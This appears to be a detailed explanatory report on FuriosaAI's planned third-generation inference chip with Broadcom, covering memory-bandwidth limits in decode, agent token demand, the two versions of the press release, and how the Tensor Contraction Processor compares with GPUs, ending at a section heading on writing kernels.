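# FuriosaAI and Broadcom's third-generation AI inference chip

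## Inference chips, FuriosaAI and Broadcom

FuriosaAI is a South Korean company that designs chips for running AI models. On 27 May 2026 it announced that it would develop its third-generation chip with Broadcom, a large American semiconductor company, as part of a system for hyperscalers (operators of very large data centres, such as Google, Microsoft and Meta). Engineering samples, the first chips customers can test before mass production, are due in the first half of 2028.

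The chip is for inference, or running a trained model to produce output. A chip specialised for AI calculations is called an accelerator; Korean sources usually use "NPU", and Broadcom uses "XPU", for much the same thing. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites an estimate that graphics processors (GPUs), mostly from Nvidia, still bring in roughly 80% of accelerator revenue. The case for a different kind of chip starts with how inference uses memory.

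### Prefill and decode

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and an ordinary model uses nearly all of them to process each token. Pope, Douglas and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, count two operations per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition. The processor has to load the weights from memory before its arithmetic units can use them, so each step has a calculation time and a memory time. The two can largely overlap, so a step takes about as long as the longer one.

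Inference has two phases, prefill and decode, which differ in what limits their speed. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt in parallel. It fetches each weight once and applies it to every token, so with a 1,000-token prompt it uses each fetched weight 1,000 times, and calculation usually limits the speed. In decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to fetch the weights again for every token. With a single user, it uses each fetched weight only once, so the arithmetic units are mostly idle and memory bandwidth (the number of bytes the memory can deliver per second) limits the speed.

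The crossover depends on the chip. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates it for Google's TPU v5e, which can do 197 trillion operations and read 820 billion bytes per second, or about 240 operations per byte. If each weight takes two bytes, one token needs one operation per byte, so about 240 tokens have to share a pass through the weights before calculation becomes the limit. Most prompts are longer than that, but a single user in decode supplies only one token per pass.

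*SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, finds some exceptions. Very short prompts (around 64 tokens) and very long ones push prefill towards the bandwidth limit, while serving many users at once pushes decode towards the calculation limit. But the typical gap is large. In Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model, decode needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill, according to *FengHuang* (2025).

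Memory also has to hold the key-value (KV) cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token so that the chip does not have to recompute them. Prefill builds this cache, and decode reads it and adds to it at every step.

### A ceiling on speed for one user

If the chip must read the weights once per token, the fastest possible speed for one user follows directly:

$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{bytes of weights read per token}}$$

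Suppose a hypothetical chip has 2,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth, performs 400 trillion operations per second, and runs a model with 50 billion one-byte weights. Reading the 50 GB of weights for each token takes 25 milliseconds, so one user gets at most 40 tokens per second. Each token requires 100 billion operations, which take 0.25 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore busy 1% of the time, and doubling their number would not raise the limit of 40 tokens per second.

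Memory bandwidth limits real chips in a similar way. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* gives a maximum of 57 tokens per second for a 70-billion-weight model on Nvidia's B200, which reads memory at 8,000 GB/s, when each weight takes two bytes. Shrinking the weights to half a byte raises the maximum to 229, a bigger gain than most new chip generations bring. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) calculates about 145 tokens per second for one user of a 7-billion-weight model on Nvidia's older A100, though the chip's arithmetic units alone could support about 10,000.

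Measured speeds fall below the ceiling because the formula leaves out KV cache reads, communication between chips and software overheads. Speculative decoding can raise the ceiling on tokens per second. A method that needs little compute predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass, so one reading of the weights can yield several tokens. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* puts the speedup at up to twofold. The formula therefore limits passes through the model per second, and it limits tokens per second to the same number only when each pass yields one token.

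### Serving many users together

Operators of large chips usually combine requests from many users into a batch, so that the chip reads the weights once to produce a token for each user. If reading the weights were the only limit on speed, ten users on the hypothetical chip would each still get 40 tokens per second, for a total of 400.

The KV cache spoils this somewhat, since every user has their own. With a batch, the minimum time per step becomes

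$$\text{step time} \ge \frac{\text{weights} + \text{users} \times \text{cache per user}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}$$

Suppose that each user's cache takes 1 GB and the chip has 100 GB of memory:

| Users in the batch | Time per step | Tokens/s for each user | Tokens/s in total | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 ms | 39 | 39 | 51 GB |
| 10 | 30 ms | 33 | 333 | 60 GB |
| 50 | 50 ms | 20 | 1,000 | 100 GB |
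| 100 | 75 ms | 13 | 1,333 | 150 GB (does not fit) |

Batching 50 users instead of one raises total throughput 25-fold but halves each user's speed. The arithmetic would take as long as reading the weights only at 100 users, and the chip runs out of memory well before that. Decode on this chip is therefore limited first by memory bandwidth and then by memory capacity.

*How To Scale Your Model* shows the same effect for a real model, Llama 2-13B, an older Meta model with a large cache, running on eight TPU v5e chips. The theoretical total rises from 201 tokens per second for one user to 659 for eight, but reaches only 964 for 240 users. A batch that size would also need 1,634 GiB of memory, but the eight chips have only 128 GiB. A cache one-fifth the size raises the total for 240 users to 4,529 tokens per second, which is much of the reason newer models have smaller caches. *Fast Transformer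 Decoding* (2019) had already distinguished the memory traffic from reading weights, which larger batches spread across more users, from the traffic from reading the cache, which they don't.

### Why agents raise the demand for tokens

An agent is a program that calls a model in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file or running a test, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model with the history so far. Each tool call therefore ends one request and starts a longer one, as *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls* (2025) describes. If a task takes 100 rounds and each adds 500 tokens, the history ends up 50,000 tokens long, but the model has received about 2.5 million tokens of input in total.

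Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured token use by eight models on 500 software problems. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, mostly as input. In 2025, Anthropic reported from its own data that an agent used only about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a group of agents working together about 15 times as many. The difference probably comes from the tasks, since long coding runs re-send an unusually large history, so none of these multiples is a reliable guide to agents in general.

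The chip doesn't have to recompute most of the re-sent text, because it can reuse the KV cache from the previous round. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) measured reuse of 84.6% to 99.5% of the input, but the share depends on the application. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found reuse of 1% or less in research agents that rearrange their context at every turn. Raw token counts thus overstate how much arithmetic agents need. They overstate the memory burden much less, because a reused cache still takes up space between rounds and the chip still has to read it for every new token.

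On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many different models, the seven-day average of token use was 7.3 trillion for agents and 1.4 trillion for humans as of August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Over 85% of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts. OpenRouter is only one platform, and it has a third category of mixed traffic that could change the ratio. Google was handling 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, up from 480 trillion a year earlier, according to TechRadar's *Future generations of AI systems will continue to accelerate* (2026), though Google doesn't specify exactly what it counts.

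### Dies, packages and networks

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. A package is the housing that holds one or more dies and connects them to the rest of the system. Chiplets are dies made separately and joined in one package, so the arithmetic and the network links, for example, can be on different dies.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies placed beside the processor in the same package. The short, wide connection between them makes it fast. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists a maximum bandwidth of 819 GB/s for a stack of HBM3, the generation in FuriosaAI's current chip, and 2,048 GB/s for a stack of HBM4. Some companies have tried to avoid HBM by keeping the weights in SRAM, a faster memory on the processor die, but its capacity is limited. Groq's chips hold only hundreds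 of megabytes each, so the system that Patel and Singh describe needs 576 of them, across about nine racks, to serve a 70-billion-weight model.

Large models do not fit on a single HBM-based chip either, so operators split them across several chips, which must exchange partial results many times for each token. A scale-up network connects a group of accelerators with fast links so that they can work on one model almost as a single machine, and a scale-out network connects these groups. Messages during decode are often small and frequent, and Ma and Patterson argue that the delay on each message therefore matters more than the network's bandwidth.

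Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models make both memory capacity and the network more important. An MoE model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. Mixtral 8×7B, an early open example, has 46.7 billion weights and uses 12.9 billion of them per token. At two bytes per weight, the memory has to hold 93 GB, but generating a token for a single user requires reading only about 26 GB. The invented chip could therefore generate at most 77 tokens per second, instead of the 21 it could manage if it read every weight. The advantage shrinks in a batch, because different users' tokens go to different experts and the chip has to read most of them. When the experts are on different chips, tokens have to cross the network to reach them.

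Until recently, chips for inference were mostly smaller versions of chips for training. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, wrote in January 2026 that no GPU or TPU had been designed solely for LLM inference, and that GPUs and TPUs are inefficient at decode. FuriosaAI and several other startups are trying to fill this gap.

### FuriosaAI up to 2025

June Paik (Baek Joon-ho in Korean) founded FuriosaAI in 2017 after designing chips at AMD and Samsung. His co-founder Hanjoon Kim, a former Samsung colleague, became chief technology officer, and the founders also included former Qualcomm engineers. The company was short of money for years. Its first investment was $1 million from Naver, the Korean search company, and the $6 million it had raised by 2021 went into its first chip, according to *Korean Chipmaker Challenges Nvidia on AI Inference Efficiency*. Jacobs recounts in *Startup FuriosaAI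 moves toward mass production with an AI chip* that the company held back executives' salaries for months in 2019 while it looked for new investors.

That first chip, Warboy, was for computer vision tasks such as recognising objects in images. According to the company database Speeda Edge, FuriosaAI introduced it in 2021 and later doubled its score on MLPerf, an industry benchmark, by improving only the compiler, which translates a model into instructions for the chip. Mass production followed in early 2023, and The Asia Business Daily's *"See You in 10 Months"... Startup Challenges Nvidia* names Kakao Enterprise, part of a large Korean internet group, as an early user. Warboy gave the company experience of taking a chip to production, though it was much simpler than a language-model accelerator.

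The second chip, RNGD (pronounced "renegade"), is a 180-watt accelerator for language models. Paik presented it in August 2024 at Hot Chips, a yearly conference for processor designers. It went into mass production in January 2026.

Meta tried to buy FuriosaAI. In March 2025 The Korea Times' *FuriosaAI rejects Meta's $800 mil. takeover offer* (2025) reported, citing unnamed industry sources, that Paik had told staff and Meta that the talks were over. According to OODA Loop's *AI Chip Startup FuriosaAI Rejects Meta's $800 Million Offer*, Bloomberg also reported the $800 million price, citing one unnamed person, and FuriosaAI declined to comment. The two sides reportedly disagreed over business direction and organisation, not price. Jacobs, drawing on a Wall Street Journal profile for which Paik gave interviews, also writes that FuriosaAI turned down Meta's attempt to acquire it. The evidence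 that Meta made an approach therefore looks fairly solid, but the price and the reason for the rejection come from anonymous sources.

### What Broadcom supplies

Broadcom sells its own network chips and also helps other firms build accelerators. The customer typically supplies the software and the architecture, including how the arithmetic units work and how data moves between them. Broadcom does much of the remaining work. Its engineers turn the logical design into an exact layout of transistors and wires that a contract manufacturer such as TSMC can produce. They add ready-made circuit blocks that nearly every accelerator needs, such as the links to memory and to other chips, and they design the package that joins the dies with the HBM. Broadcom also makes Ethernet switches that can connect the finished accelerators.

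A company with a good processor design but little experience of packaging or networks can save years by working with Broadcom, though it then depends on a supplier that also works for its competitors. Broadcom has extended its agreements with Google and Meta to cover further generations of AI chips, according to *FuriosaAI и Broadcom создадут ИИ-ускоритель для платформы инференса для агентной эры*, an article on the Russian trade site ServerNews. In June 2026, Broadcom and OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño, an inference chip developed in nine months, according to Shilov (2026) in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*. Shilov adds that the two firms disclosed few details.

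Google, Meta and OpenAI want these chips largely for their own services, so they can be fairly sure they will use what they order. FuriosaAI has no such services, so it has to find buyers for its chip.

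## What the two companies announced in May 2026

FuriosaAI published the news on 27 May 2026 in a post on its website and in a press release distributed through Business Wire. A Korean statement followed on 28 May. The plan is to turn FuriosaAI's current processor architecture, the Tensor Contraction Processor (TCP), into a chip made of several dies in one package, and to build a system that connects many of these chips.

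### Who does what

FuriosaAI contributes the architecture and software, and Broadcom contributes the packaging, the Ethernet switches, and circuit blocks for Ethernet and PCIe (the standard link between a processor and the cards in a server). The Korean statement also covers planned cooperation on servers and racks, according to *브로드컴 손잡은 퓨리오사AI…3세대 NPU에 칩렛 기술 협력* (2026), an article in the Korean business newspaper 머니투데이.

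In the release, FuriosaAI doesn't say who handles the physical layout of the 2nm compute die, which does the arithmetic, or who makes the boards and racks. Broadcom normally does the layout in such deals, and the "XPU Technology and IP Platform" mentioned in the release probably covers it.

FuriosaAI still has substantial software work to do. It already has a compiler for models written in PyTorch, the most common AI programming framework, and a lower-level programming interface for developers who want more control. In its web post, FuriosaAI promises that developers can deploy new models in days instead of months. But current systems connect at most eight of its RNGD cards. LeMagIT's *Puces IA : le prochain RGND de FuriosaAI fonctionnera en cluster*, a French trade article, points out that the same software will have to spread work over many more chips, in different servers. Broadcom can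 supply the links and switches for this, but FuriosaAI is responsible for the software, according to the announcement.

### The intended customers and the promised efficiency

The target market is "global hyperscale environments". For FuriosaAI this would be a big step up from RNGD, which fits into ordinary air-cooled servers.

Charlie Kawwas, president of Broadcom's Semiconductor Solutions Group, said that compute alone no longer determines inference performance, which increasingly depends on reusing data and on efficient communication across servers and racks. He said the two companies were building a platform to address "the key bottlenecks of large-scale agentic AI". His view fits what is known about decode, where memory and communication usually matter more than arithmetic, but Broadcom also has a commercial interest in promoting it because the company sells network equipment.

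June Paik, FuriosaAI's chief executive, said Broadcom's infrastructure would let his company "move beyond the chip level" and offer a complete product. He argued that RNGD had already proved the architecture's performance and efficiency, and promised "industry-leading performance per watt" for even the largest and most complex models. RNGD's record is relevant to the processor design, but it provides little evidence about a network of hundreds of chips or about packaging that RNGD doesn't use.

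Performance per watt matters to hyperscalers because many of them can't get as much electricity as they want. With one megawatt available for accelerators, an operator can generate 2 million tokens per second using chips that produce 2 tokens per second per watt, or 3 million using chips that produce 3, regardless of how fast each chip is.

FuriosaAI says the new chip will beat "state-of-the-art GPUs" on this measure, but it gives no figure and doesn't say which GPUs it means. If the chip turned out 1.5 times as efficient as the best GPU of May 2026, and GPUs doubled their efficiency by 2028, it would be 25% less efficient than the best GPU when it arrived. The release also doesn't give the model, batch size or minimum speed per user, all of which the comparison needs. It promises greater "token density" without defining the term. The web post uses the phrase when discussing racks with limited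 power, so it probably means tokens per rack.

Press coverage sometimes made the claim stronger. According to the headline of Mujtaba's *FuriosaAI Ditches GPU Playbook For 2nm Broadcom-Built Inference Chip*, FuriosaAI claims more memory bandwidth than the most efficient GPUs. In the release, FuriosaAI says only that its design focuses on moving data at high bandwidth and that this will make it more efficient than GPUs.

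### "Beyond a traditional ASIC partnership"

An ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) is a chip designed for one kind of task. FuriosaAI describes its deal as "moving beyond" the usual division of work, in which the customer supplies the architecture and Broadcom does much of the rest.

Most of the tasks in the release are conventional. Broadcom also sells packaging, Ethernet and PCIe blocks, and its general accelerator platform to other custom-chip customers. In February 2026, for example, Broadcom (2026) announced that it had begun shipping a 2nm processor for Fujitsu, built on a platform that both stacks dies and places them side by side. It said that accelerators for other customers would follow on the same platform from the second half of 2026. FuriosaAI hasn't said whether its chip will use this platform, but the Fujitsu processor makes the plan more plausible because it shows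 that Broadcom can already deliver a 2nm product with several dies.

Broadcom's deal with FuriosaAI covers switches and work on racks as well as the chip, much like its deal with OpenAI. According to OpenAI and Broadcom (2026), OpenAI designed the Jalapeño inference chip, while Broadcom and the electronics manufacturer Celestica helped with chip implementation, boards, rack integration and networking, including Broadcom's Tomahawk switch chips. OpenAI and Broadcom also announced several generations of chips, and data centres with gigawatts of capacity, starting in 2026 with Microsoft and other partners. FuriosaAI and Broadcom announced only one generation and no deployments.

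The phrase is accurate if "traditional" means that Broadcom delivers only a chip, but it would mislead readers who took it to mean that Broadcom shares the financial risk, invests in FuriosaAI or has promised to find customers, since none of that is in the release.

The type of customer may be more unusual. TrendForce's *Broadcom Partners With FuriosaAI on 2nm AI Chip Reportedly Made by TSMC* (2026) cites a ZDNet report that Broadcom used to focus on firms without their own chip-design teams and is now also seeking out chip startups. Two other Korean startups, Rebellions and DeepX, are reportedly considering working with it. ZDNet's unnamed industry sources say Broadcom's high prices drove away some global customers, which pushed it to look for new ones. If that is right, Broadcom's willingness to work with FuriosaAI is weaker evidence of confidence in the TCP design than it might seem, especially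 since a supplier that charges for its engineering can profit even if the chip sells poorly.

### Two versions of the press release

Two versions of the release circulated under the same Business Wire number. The first dates from 27 May, and GamesBeat's *FuriosaAI partners with Broadcom on third AI inference platform* reproduces nearly all of it. The second was circulating by 28 May, the date on the copy in TechIntelPro's *FuriosaAI Partners With Broadcom for Inference Platform* (2026), which credits Business Wire.

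| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| What the TCP architecture becomes | A multi-die chiplet system | A scale-up inference platform |
| Intended work | High-volume token production for hyperscalers | Serving frontier agentic systems for hyperscalers |
| Size of the system | Clusters of "thousands of nodes" | "Hundreds of chips at rack scale" |
| Dies | A 2nm compute die, joined with other dies | Adds a dedicated input/output die |

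Business Wire's standard mark for a corrected release is "CORRECTING and REPLACING" at the start of the headline, followed by a request to replace the earlier text, as in a summer 2026 release in its *Newsroom*. The copy of FuriosaAI's 27 May release has no such notice, and its "Release Versions" heading has nothing under it. This is only weak evidence that the release was never corrected, since an original wouldn't carry a notice of its own later correction. TechIntelPro's copy has no notice either, but TechIntelPro gave it a new headline and could have removed the notice in doing so.

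The shared number suggests that the second text is a revision and not a separate release. Business Wire's *Revision Management*, a technical guide for news organisations, describes a system in which each new version of a story keeps the same number and gets a new revision suffix. The guide's examples are from 2006, so the practice may have changed. There is no sign that Business Wire marked a correction, and FuriosaAI has given no public reason for the new wording.

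The earlier figure, thousands of nodes, and the later one, hundreds of chips, count different things. A "node" can be a single chip or a whole server. If each node were a server with eight chips, as in the largest RNGD systems, 2,000 nodes would contain 16,000 chips. "Hundreds of chips at rack scale" more likely describes the scale-up network. An operator could connect eight such networks of 250 chips each through a slower scale-out network, for a total of 2,000 chips, so both figures could be true of the same product.

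The second wording is more useful to a buyer, because the size of the scale-up network affects which models the system can serve well. FuriosaAI also commits to less numerically in this version. It gives readers reason to drop the idea that "thousands of nodes" meant thousands of chips working almost as one machine, which the first version never clearly supported.

The design probably already included the input/output die when the first version came out. Mujtaba, whose article otherwise follows that version, describes a company image of the chip with two compute dies, two input/output dies and 12 places for memory stacks. Kawwas also mentioned "Ethernet scale-up" in the first version, so the plan to use Ethernet for the fast network predates the second. FuriosaAI most likely made the change to describe the network more precisely.

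News reports then mixed the two. ServerNews wrote on 29 May that the chip would have a separate input/output die for Scale-Up Ethernet, Broadcom's specification for using Ethernet as a scale-up network, and that it would link hundreds of chips. It also mentioned "dual-layer" HBM4/4E memory, a phrase that appears in neither version of the release. Converge Digest's *FuriosaAI Taps Broadcom for Rack-Scale AI Inference Architecture* (2026) had used the same phrase two days earlier, alongside "thousands of nodes". Its quotation from Paik is also shorter than the release's and omits the software. Perhaps some journalists received a draft or extra briefing material. Neither outlet explains "dual-layer", which is unlikely to mean two memory dies per stack, since HBM4 stacks typically have 12 or more.

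### The official timetable

FuriosaAI states that "sampling is scheduled to begin in the first half of 2028", which is 19 to 25 months after the announcement. 머니투데이 makes clear that this means producing engineering samples, and calls the date a target. (The release also mentions "post-training sampling", which has nothing to do with the timetable. It means having a model generate many answers so that developers can use them to train it further.)

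The release doesn't support LeMagIT's reading of the date as a market launch at the beginning of 2028. Tests on the samples may reveal faults that require a new version of the silicon, and customers need time to adapt their software. FuriosaAI gave no date for mass production, the first complete racks or tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. In October 2026, FuriosaAI (2026) presented a new funding round partly as a way to accelerate its next-generation silicon, so the chip was still in development then.

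### What the companies left out

The release quotes a senior Broadcom executive by name, which is good evidence that the project exists. It is also good evidence that FuriosaAI had settled on a 2nm compute die and a new generation of memory by May 2026. It is much weaker evidence of Broadcom's obligations, because FuriosaAI issued the text and is the only press contact listed. By contrast, OpenAI and Broadcom announced Jalapeño jointly, and Broadcom's chief executive spoke for the company. The release could not establish how efficient the new chip is, because the chip had not yet been built.

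FuriosaAI disclosed neither the price of the chip nor what it will pay Broadcom, and the Korean press's estimates of the contract's value come from industry sources. It also gave no production volumes, so it is unclear whether the companies are planning for thousands of chips or hundreds of thousands. The release gave no power figure for the chip or the rack, so readers can't estimate the promised performance per watt. It listed the memory as "HBM4/4E", which left the choice between two generations open, and gave no memory capacity or bandwidth. FuriosaAI published some of the missing specifications in September 2026.

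The release also doesn't name the foundry that will manufacture the 2nm die. Paik mentions TSMC only as the maker of RNGD. TrendForce attributes the report that TSMC will make the new die to The Asia Business Daily, not to the release. TSMC is a reasonable guess because it makes RNGD, but Broadcom's involvement doesn't confirm it. *삼성전자, 브로드컴과 290조원 AI 반도체 협력* (박, 2026) reports that Samsung and Broadcom signed a memorandum in July 2026 on more than $200 billion of business through 2030. The memorandum covers manufacturing Broadcom's AI chips on Samsung processes of 2nm and below. The report doesn't mention FuriosaAI.

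FuriosaAI didn't name a customer for the new chip. Samsung SDS and LG AI Research appear in the release only as organisations that have validated RNGD, and neither is one of the global hyperscalers that FuriosaAI says it is building the new system for.

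## How the Tensor Contraction Processor works

The new chip takes its processor architecture, the Tensor Contraction Processor (TCP), from FuriosaAI's RNGD. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) described it in *TCP*, presented at the computer architecture conference ISCA, and Paik (2024) covered it in his Hot Chips talk, *RNGD*. Most AI chips multiply small matrices of a fixed size, so software has to divide every calculation to fit. In both accounts, TCP instead treats a whole tensor contraction as its basic operation, which lets the software choose how to divide each one.

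### Tensor contraction

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of axes. A list has one axis and a matrix has two. The data inside a language model often have three: one for the users in the batch, one for the tokens, and one for the numbers that represent each token. A contraction combines two tensors that share an axis. It multiplies the matching numbers along that axis and adds up the products, so the shared axis disappears from the result.

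Matrix multiplication is the special case in which both tensors have two axes:

$$C_{mn} = \sum_k A_{mk} B_{kn}$$

If a row of A is (1, 2) and a column of B is (3, 4), the matching entry of C is 1×3 + 2×4 = 11. This sum of paired products is a dot product.

Kim and colleagues give an example from a language model, in which b stands for the user, l for the token's position, e for the numbers that represent the token, and f for the layer's outputs:

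$$Y_{blf} = \sum_e X_{ble} W_{ef}$$

Suppose there are 2 users with 3 tokens each, and each token has 4 input numbers and 8 outputs. The input X has 24 numbers, the weights W have 32, and the result Y has 48. Each result is the sum of 4 products, so the contraction takes 192 multiplications. Each input number is used in 8 multiplications and each weight in 6. A chip that fetched both numbers again for every multiplication would make 384 reads, although there are only 56 different numbers to read.

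Software could also merge the first two axes of X into 6 rows and treat the contraction as an ordinary matrix multiplication. FuriosaAI writes that contraction improves efficiency only when combined with hardware built for it. The gain depends on how freely the chip can divide and order the 192 multiplications, and how often it can reuse a number it has fetched. Contractions are the right target because they made up over 99% of the arithmetic in BERT, an older language model from Google, according to a Hot Chips slide reproduced by the hardware site ServeTheHome.

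### The path of the data

RNGD has eight processing elements, each with 64 working slices. A slice has its own 512 KB of SRAM and its own arithmetic units, so the chip has 512 slices and 256 MB of SRAM in total. A contraction goes through five steps:

1. A DMA engine, which copies data without tying up the processor, moves the tensors from HBM into the slices' SRAM. It can rearrange the axes on the way, so that each slice gets the part it needs.
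2. Each slice's fetch unit reads its part in a planned order and passes it to the fetch network, which connects the slices and can deliver the same numbers to many of them.
3. In each slice, eight dot-product engines receive the same incoming numbers. Each engine multiplies them by different numbers from its own registers (tiny memories next to the arithmetic units) and adds up the products.
4. A vector engine handles work that isn't a contraction, such as exponentials. It can take results straight from the dot-product engines, with no trip to memory in between.
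5. A commit unit writes the results back to SRAM in the layout that the next operation needs.

With 8-bit numbers, each dot-product engine does 64 multiplications per clock cycle, and the whole chip does 262,144. At a billion cycles per second, that is about 524 trillion operations per second, including additions, which is close to the chip's official rating of 512 trillion.

A small CPU core in each processing element fills a queue of commands, and the DMA engine fetches the next tensors while the slices work on the current ones. For one large layer of Meta's Llama 2-7B, Kim and colleagues split the weights into thirds and load each third while the chip works on the previous one.

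### Where reuse saves traffic

Kim and colleagues show the benefit with an attention layer, in which the model compares a "query" vector for each token with a "key" vector for every token. Their example has 256 tokens, with 128 numbers in each vector. Each of 16 slices keeps 16 keys in its registers. The chip reads a query from SRAM once, and the eight engines in the first slice compare it with eight keys and then with the other eight. The query then moves over the fetch network to each of the other slices in turn, so one read serves 256 comparisons. With 8-bit numbers, the chip reads 32 KB of queries from SRAM in total, instead of 8 MB if it fetched the query again for each comparison.

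This kind of reuse saves energy inside the chip, but it doesn't reduce the traffic from HBM. The SRAM does that, by holding intermediate results that would otherwise go out to HBM and back. It is also much faster: at 128 GB/s per slice, the 512 slices can together read about 66 TB/s, or 44 times the 1.5 TB/s that HBM delivers. (Kim and colleagues list 384 TB/s for the SRAM, which probably includes the registers.)

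Neither kind of reuse helps much with the weights in decode. The decode example in *Kernel Design*, a chapter of FuriosaAI's programming manual, multiplies a 256 × 2,048 matrix of weights by one token's vector. Each of 256 slices receives one row of the matrix and the whole vector, so the chip uses each number in the vector 256 times but each of the 524,288 weights only once. A model with billions of weights doesn't fit in the 256 MB of on-chip memory, so HBM bandwidth limits a single user's speed on TCP as it does on a GPU. For a model with 7 billion one-byte weights, RNGD's limit is about 214 passes per second.

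Long prompts need more SRAM. Attention produces a score for every pair of tokens, so a prompt twice as long produces four times as many scores. GPU software usually relies on FlashAttention, which works through the scores in small blocks so that they never have to go to main memory. FuriosaAI wrote in its *Hot Chips 2024 recap* that RNGD doesn't need it. That seems right for short prompts. But with Llama 2-7B, Kim and colleagues found that the scores no longer fit in SRAM beyond about 2,000 tokens, and that the extra memory traffic then slightly reduces how much useful work the arithmetic units do. Agents often have histories far longer than that. In *Hello, TCP!*, another chapter of the manual, FuriosaAI promised to add a FlashAttention example, so it apparently sees a use for the method on RNGD.

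### How the compiler chooses a plan

The compiler decides how to spread each tensor over the slices (FuriosaAI calls this the "lowered shape") and in what order to do the multiplications (the "tactic").

On a chip with four slices, the compiler can split the weights of the earlier contraction with 192 multiplications along f or e. Either way, each slice stores 8 weights and does 48 multiplications. If the compiler splits along f, each slice receives all 24 inputs and produces 12 finished results. If it splits along e, each slice needs only 6 inputs but produces partial sums for all 48 results, which the chip must then add up across the slices. Splitting along f therefore moves more inputs but fewer results.

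The best choice for one layer may also be bad for the next. If a layer leaves its results in a different layout from the one the next layer needs, the compiler must add a step to rearrange them. It therefore tries to plan the whole model together. It breaks the model into simple operations, groups these into kernels (routines that the chip runs as a unit), picks a layout and order for each kernel, and translates the result into hardware commands. It then schedules the commands and assigns memory to them. There are too many possible schedules to check, so the compiler combines rules of thumb with integer programming and genetic algorithms, which improve a set of candidate solutions by mixing and varying them.

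This search only works if the compiler can compare plans without running them. On TCP, software fixes the routes through the fetch network and the order of operations in advance, so execution times are fairly predictable. Kim and colleagues also used chip-design software to estimate the power that different tactics need for the same attention layer. Among tactics that took equally long, those that kept all eight dot-product engines busy used less power.

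### GPUs and the "legacy tax"

A GPU runs thousands of threads, each a small sequence of instructions. The threads in a group carry out the same instruction on different data, which is called SIMT (single instruction, multiple threads). When one group has to wait for memory, the GPU switches to another, and caches automatically keep copies of recently used data. This design suits many kinds of programs but makes exact timing hard to predict. For matrix work, Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs have special units that multiply tiles of a fixed size, according to an article on RNGD by the hardware site Chips and Cheese.

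A fixed-size compute unit can waste arithmetic. If it handles 128 numbers at a time and an axis has 130, it needs two passes and uses only 51% of its capacity. TCP can regroup its slices to fit the calculation. *FuriosaAI RNGD* (Choi, Park et al., 2025) gives an example with four slices, which can all share the same input or work in pairs, with each pair splitting longer dot products between its two slices. TCP still wastes some arithmetic on Llama 2-7B, because one of the model's axes isn't a power of two and the software has to pad it with unused entries.

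In its May 2026 announcement, FuriosaAI argued that GPUs carry a "legacy tax" from their origins in graphics. According to the company, their thread model handles irregular memory access and frequent communication poorly, and efficiency drops sharply once an AI model is too large for the caches.

This describes older GPUs better than current ones, whose matrix units do most of the arithmetic in AI models. Since the H100, released in 2022, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have had a Tensor Memory Accelerator, which copies multidimensional blocks of data into on-chip memory while other work continues, much like TCP's DMA engine. Languages such as Triton spare programmers from managing individual threads. A large community has also spent years tuning GPU software. Kim and colleagues themselves observe that academic researchers have regularly written faster GPU code than the manufacturer, which then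 adopted their ideas. FuriosaAI can't yet rely on such outside help.

The ISCA paper has some measurements relevant to the size of this overhead. Kim and colleagues compared TCP with two Nvidia GPUs, the L40S and the H100, on Llama 2-7B with 8-bit numbers. In the throughput tests, each user had about 2,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output.

| | L40S | H100 | TCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit operations (trillion/s) | 733 | 1,979 | 512 |
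| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 0.86 | 3.35 | 1.5 |
| Rated power (W) | 350 | 700 | 150 |
| Time for a prompt of about 2,000 tokens (ms) | 73 | 36 | 65 |
| Tokens/s, 16 users | 531 | – | 935 |
| Tokens/s, 32 users | – | 2,230 | 1,293 |

The prompt-processing times are the best evidence for the architecture. The model has about 6.7 billion weights, so processing the prompt takes roughly 27 trillion operations. Based on the measured times, TCP ran at about 80% of its peak speed, the L40S at 50% and the H100 at 40%. TCP processed the prompt faster than the L40S despite having a 30% lower peak speed.

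The throughput results are weaker evidence for the architecture than the headline figures suggest, because TCP's advantage per watt largely reflects its higher memory bandwidth per watt. Per watt of rated power, TCP produced 4.1 times as many tokens as the L40S and 2.7 times as many as the H100, with 4.1 and 2.1 times their memory bandwidth. Per unit of bandwidth, it produced only 1% more tokens than the L40S and 29% more than the H100. Kim and colleagues also attribute the advantage to bandwidth relative to power. The architecture may still account for some of the low power rating, since it spends less energy on control and on moving data. But TCP also has only about a quarter of the H100's peak arithmetic throughput. Decode leaves most of that capacity idle anyway, so a competitor could also reduce it to save power.

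All these figures are rough. The GPU speeds come from Nvidia's published results, and the power figures are ratings, not measurements. Kim and colleagues don't say whether they simulated or measured TCP's speeds. Paik dates the first silicon to May 2024 and the first language-model demonstration to July, so the speeds were probably simulated. The finished card is rated at 180 watts, which would reduce the advantage over the H100 from 2.7-fold to about 2.25-fold. Choi and colleagues later tested real cards on a different model and reported an advantage of only 46%.

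### Two ways to write kernels

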